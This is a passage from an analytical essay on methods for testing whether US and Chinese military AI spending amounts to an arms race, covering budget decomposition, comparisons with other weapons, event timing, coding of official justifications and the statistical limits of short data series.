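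Scope matters much more, because the 2026 and 2027 figures don't cover the same things. The $25.7 billion still includes $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and upkeep, which may have had no counterpart in the 2026 figure. Without that money, the rise is about $8 billion, and the budget part makes up about 82 per cent of it. But the narrow figure may also leave out the armed services' own drone programmes, which the 2026 figure may include. For instance, the Department of War lists one uncrewed ship in a different section of its request. If the missing programmes came to $10 billion (an invented number), the budget part would fall to 29 per cent.

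The timing of the spending could reverse the result. If the Pentagon spread the $25.7 billion in multi-year drone money evenly over four years, it would come to $6.4 billion a year. That is less than half of the 2026 request, so there would be no increase.

Part of the growth exists only because the budget and the share rose together. The formula above assigns this joint growth to the share part, but the equally valid ΔA = s₁ΔM + M₀Δs assigns it to the budget part, which then accounts for 68 per cent of the narrow rise and 38 per cent of the wide one. Any published split should give both versions or their average.

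The split is arithmetic and doesn't identify causes. AI's share could rise because a state is reacting to China, applying lessons from Ukraine or favouring drone manufacturers. The split is most useful as a first filter. If AI's share isn't rising in either state, a separate AI spending race is unlikely and there is little point in estimating β. If it is rising in both, the next step is to find out why.

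### Munitions, ships and hypersonic missiles

Military spending on AI may be growing quickly, but spending on similar technologies may be too. Comparing AI with other military technologies can help distinguish an AI arms race from general rearmament, provided the analyst picks technologies that share some of the possible causes of AI's growth but not others.

Comparing AI spending with munitions spending is a good way to check the influence of recent wars. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have increased demand for missiles as well as drones, so if spending on munitions grows as fast as spending on AI, the wars are a plausible reason for both. The 2027 request includes $4.8 billion for 373 THAAD missile interceptors, partly to replace those the Army fired the previous year.

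Rivalry with China in the Pacific gives the Pentagon much more reason to buy submarines than the land war in Ukraine does. If spending on AI and shipbuilding rises together, the likely explanation is a general build-up against China. Hypersonic missiles are a useful comparison because they are also new, expensive to develop and part of the competition with China. If AI spending grows much faster than spending on hypersonic missiles, novelty and rivalry in general are probably not enough to explain it.

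With invented growth rates, the comparison might go as follows.

| Technology | Growth in spending | AI growth minus this |
|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy | 60% | |
| Munitions | 65% | −5 points |
| Ships | 20% | +40 points |
| Hypersonic missiles | 25% | +35 points |

The munitions row suggests that the Pentagon was mainly buying what recent wars had used up or made popular. The last two rows alone would give the impression that AI spending was outpacing the rest.

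The actual figures for 2027 do not yet allow this test. The one-off part of the request includes $47.0 billion for munitions, $7.7 billion for ships and about $0.8 billion for hypersonic programmes, but the document gives no 2026 figures for comparison. These figures also cover only part of the spending. The technology and autonomy package is 13 times as large as the one-off money for ships, mostly because shipbuilding money is in the ordinary budget. A fair comparison would require adding up spending on each technology across both parts of the request for both 2026 and 2027.

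It is better to compare growth in dollars than changes in budget share, because when one technology's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall. Shares of world publications have the same problem. Even in dollars, spending on the comparison technologies can be affected by AI spending. If the Navy gives up a destroyer to pay for drones, ship spending falls because AI spending rose, and the gap between them exaggerates how unusual AI's growth is.

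### Before and after an announcement

Because a reaction must come after its cause, one possible test is to compare a state's AI purchases just before and just after its rival announces something new.

Two events in 2017 show the difficulty. In April, the Pentagon set up Project Maven, a team to speed up its use of machine learning, and in July, China published its national AI development plan. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) gives both dates in its account of how AI became a military priority. A government is unlikely to write a plan for its whole economy in three months, so most of the work on China's plan had presumably begun before Maven.

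The American response is no easier to identify. China published its plan after the Pentagon had sent Congress its 2018 request, so the first request that could have reflected it was the one for 2019, released in February 2018. But Cornillie, counting keywords for Bloomberg Government, found only $1.4 billion of AI research in that request. The figure jumped to $4.0 billion a year later. That could be a delayed reaction to China, since large budgets take time to change. It could equally be a result of the Pentagon's own AI strategy and its new Joint AI Center, which both came between the two requests. Part of the increase was also older research whose descriptions had only recently begun to mention AI.

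Researchers disagree about which event started the competition. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, notes that some observers date it to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and others to the Third Offset, an American strategy of about 2014, while Kot traces its roots to the 1990s. An analyst who tries three starting dates with three delays each runs nine tests. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent level is 37 per cent.

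Some events also happened too close together for analysts to separate their effects. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT's release. A rise in Chinese military AI purchases in 2023 could be a response to either event, or the result of Chinese buyers paying more for scarce chips. CSET's large collections of Chinese records begin in January 2023, so they do not cover the period before either event.

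Replicator would make a better test. The Pentagon announced this drone programme in August 2023 and said openly that it was meant to counter China. CSET's collection of Chinese military requests to suppliers covers the months before and after that date. Requests should change sooner than contracts or budgets, because officers can ask for a new system long before they pay for it.

Suppose that the Chinese military published 40 requests a month for systems to defeat drone swarms before August 2023, and 60 a month in the following year, a rise of 50 per cent. If its other AI requests rose by 20 per cent over the same period, the extra 30 percentage points might be a reaction to the announcement of Replicator. (These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have done the count.) The analyst would then need to repeat the comparison around dates with no relevant announcement. If splitting the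 data at an ordinary week in March 2024 produces a gap of the same size, the August result is not evidence of a reaction to Replicator.

Buzan's framework, as Shkurti Özdemir describes it, also requires awareness, since a state can't react to a programme it doesn't know about. It may learn of one through spies long before the public announcement, so a flat trend after the announcement is only weak evidence that it didn't react.

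### What the budget documents say

The last approach is to read how officials justify AI spending and record whether they mention a rival's AI. A simple coding scheme could sort each justification into one of five groups:

- it names a rival's AI or autonomous weapons
- it names a rival, but not its AI
- it refers to unnamed adversaries
- it refers to a war or to general technical progress
- it gives only internal reasons, such as lower costs

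Two people should code the documents separately, since "our adversaries" in a paragraph about AI could plausibly go in more than one group.

The section on AI and drones in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request names no country. It justifies the mass purchase of small drones by "lessons learned from recent conflicts", and says that the AI projects show what the Pentagon needs "to stay ahead of our adversaries". For the computing centres, the largest AI item, it mainly argues that the existing processors are scattered and wasteful. On this evidence, recent wars and inefficiency account for more of the package than Chinese AI does.

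That is a fair description of the text, but officials write these documents to persuade Congress, and they can mention China to help sell a programme or leave it out for diplomatic reasons. The classified item for "AI-enabled deterrence", perhaps the most likely to be aimed at a particular rival, has almost no public justification to code.

The method is stronger if it compares AI programmes with other military programmes. If officials cite China to justify AI, ships and barracks alike, the references are not evidence of anything particular to AI. If they cite Chinese AI more often over time in AI programmes, while references to China stay level elsewhere, that is better evidence of an AI arms race. The evidence is stronger still if the programmes for which they cite Chinese AI also grow faster than the others. Someone would have to make the same comparison for China, where the procurement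 requests that Probasco and colleagues read are probably the best public material. Many of those requests are vague, and they describe what a buyer wants more often than why.

### Ten yearly points

All of these tests would have too few observations even with perfect data, because military AI budgets have been worth measuring for only about a decade and most figures are annual.

With ten pairs of yearly figures, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. (The threshold is r = t ÷ √(t² + 8), where t is 2.306.) A correlation of 1 means that two series move in perfect step, and 0.63 is strong by the standards of international politics. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test on ten pairs would detect it only about 30 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 29 years of data.

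The AI regression needs even more, because it estimates five numbers. Ten yearly figures give nine yearly changes, which leaves only four degrees of freedom. The correlation between a rival's AI spending and a state's own, after allowing for the other terms, would then have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Finding no significant reaction would therefore be almost uninformative, and a significant estimate would probably exaggerate the reaction, since only very large estimates can reach significance.

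Short series also bias estimates. Dunne and colleagues note that such estimates understate how strongly this year's spending depends on last year's. This makes what Richardson called fatigue look stronger than it is.

Errors in the figures cause further trouble, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- Random errors in the rival's figures hide a reaction. If half of the year-to-year variation in estimates of Chinese AI spending is noise, a simple regression will find a reaction about half its true size.
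- Shared errors imitate one. If "AI" becomes fashionable in both countries, officials in both will relabel old programmes, and the two keyword counts will rise together.
- An error in a state's own figure for one year affects two of the terms. If the figure is too high by accident, the next year's growth looks too low, which again resembles fatigue.

Monthly or quarterly contract data would provide more points. Ten years of quarters would lower the threshold for a simple correlation from 0.63 to 0.31 if the quarters were independent. They aren't, because agencies spend according to a yearly budget and often rush to sign contracts before it runs out. Adding more countries also helps, as in one study of 136 states, but only if one assumes that countries react to their rivals in roughly similar ways. When Dunne and colleagues, who conducted that study, divided their sample by income, they found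 no systematic pattern in the differences and concluded that spending by two hostile states may depend on their whole relationship and not just on each other's budgets.

The United States and China have even fewer than ten comparable yearly data points. The Pentagon's series has no figure for 2023, and its scope changes in 2026 and again in 2027. CSET's data on Chinese contracts, collected by one consistent method, cover only 2023 and 2024. If researchers kept collecting the Chinese records by the same rules and matched them with American contracts, they would have ten yearly points once the 2032 data were complete.
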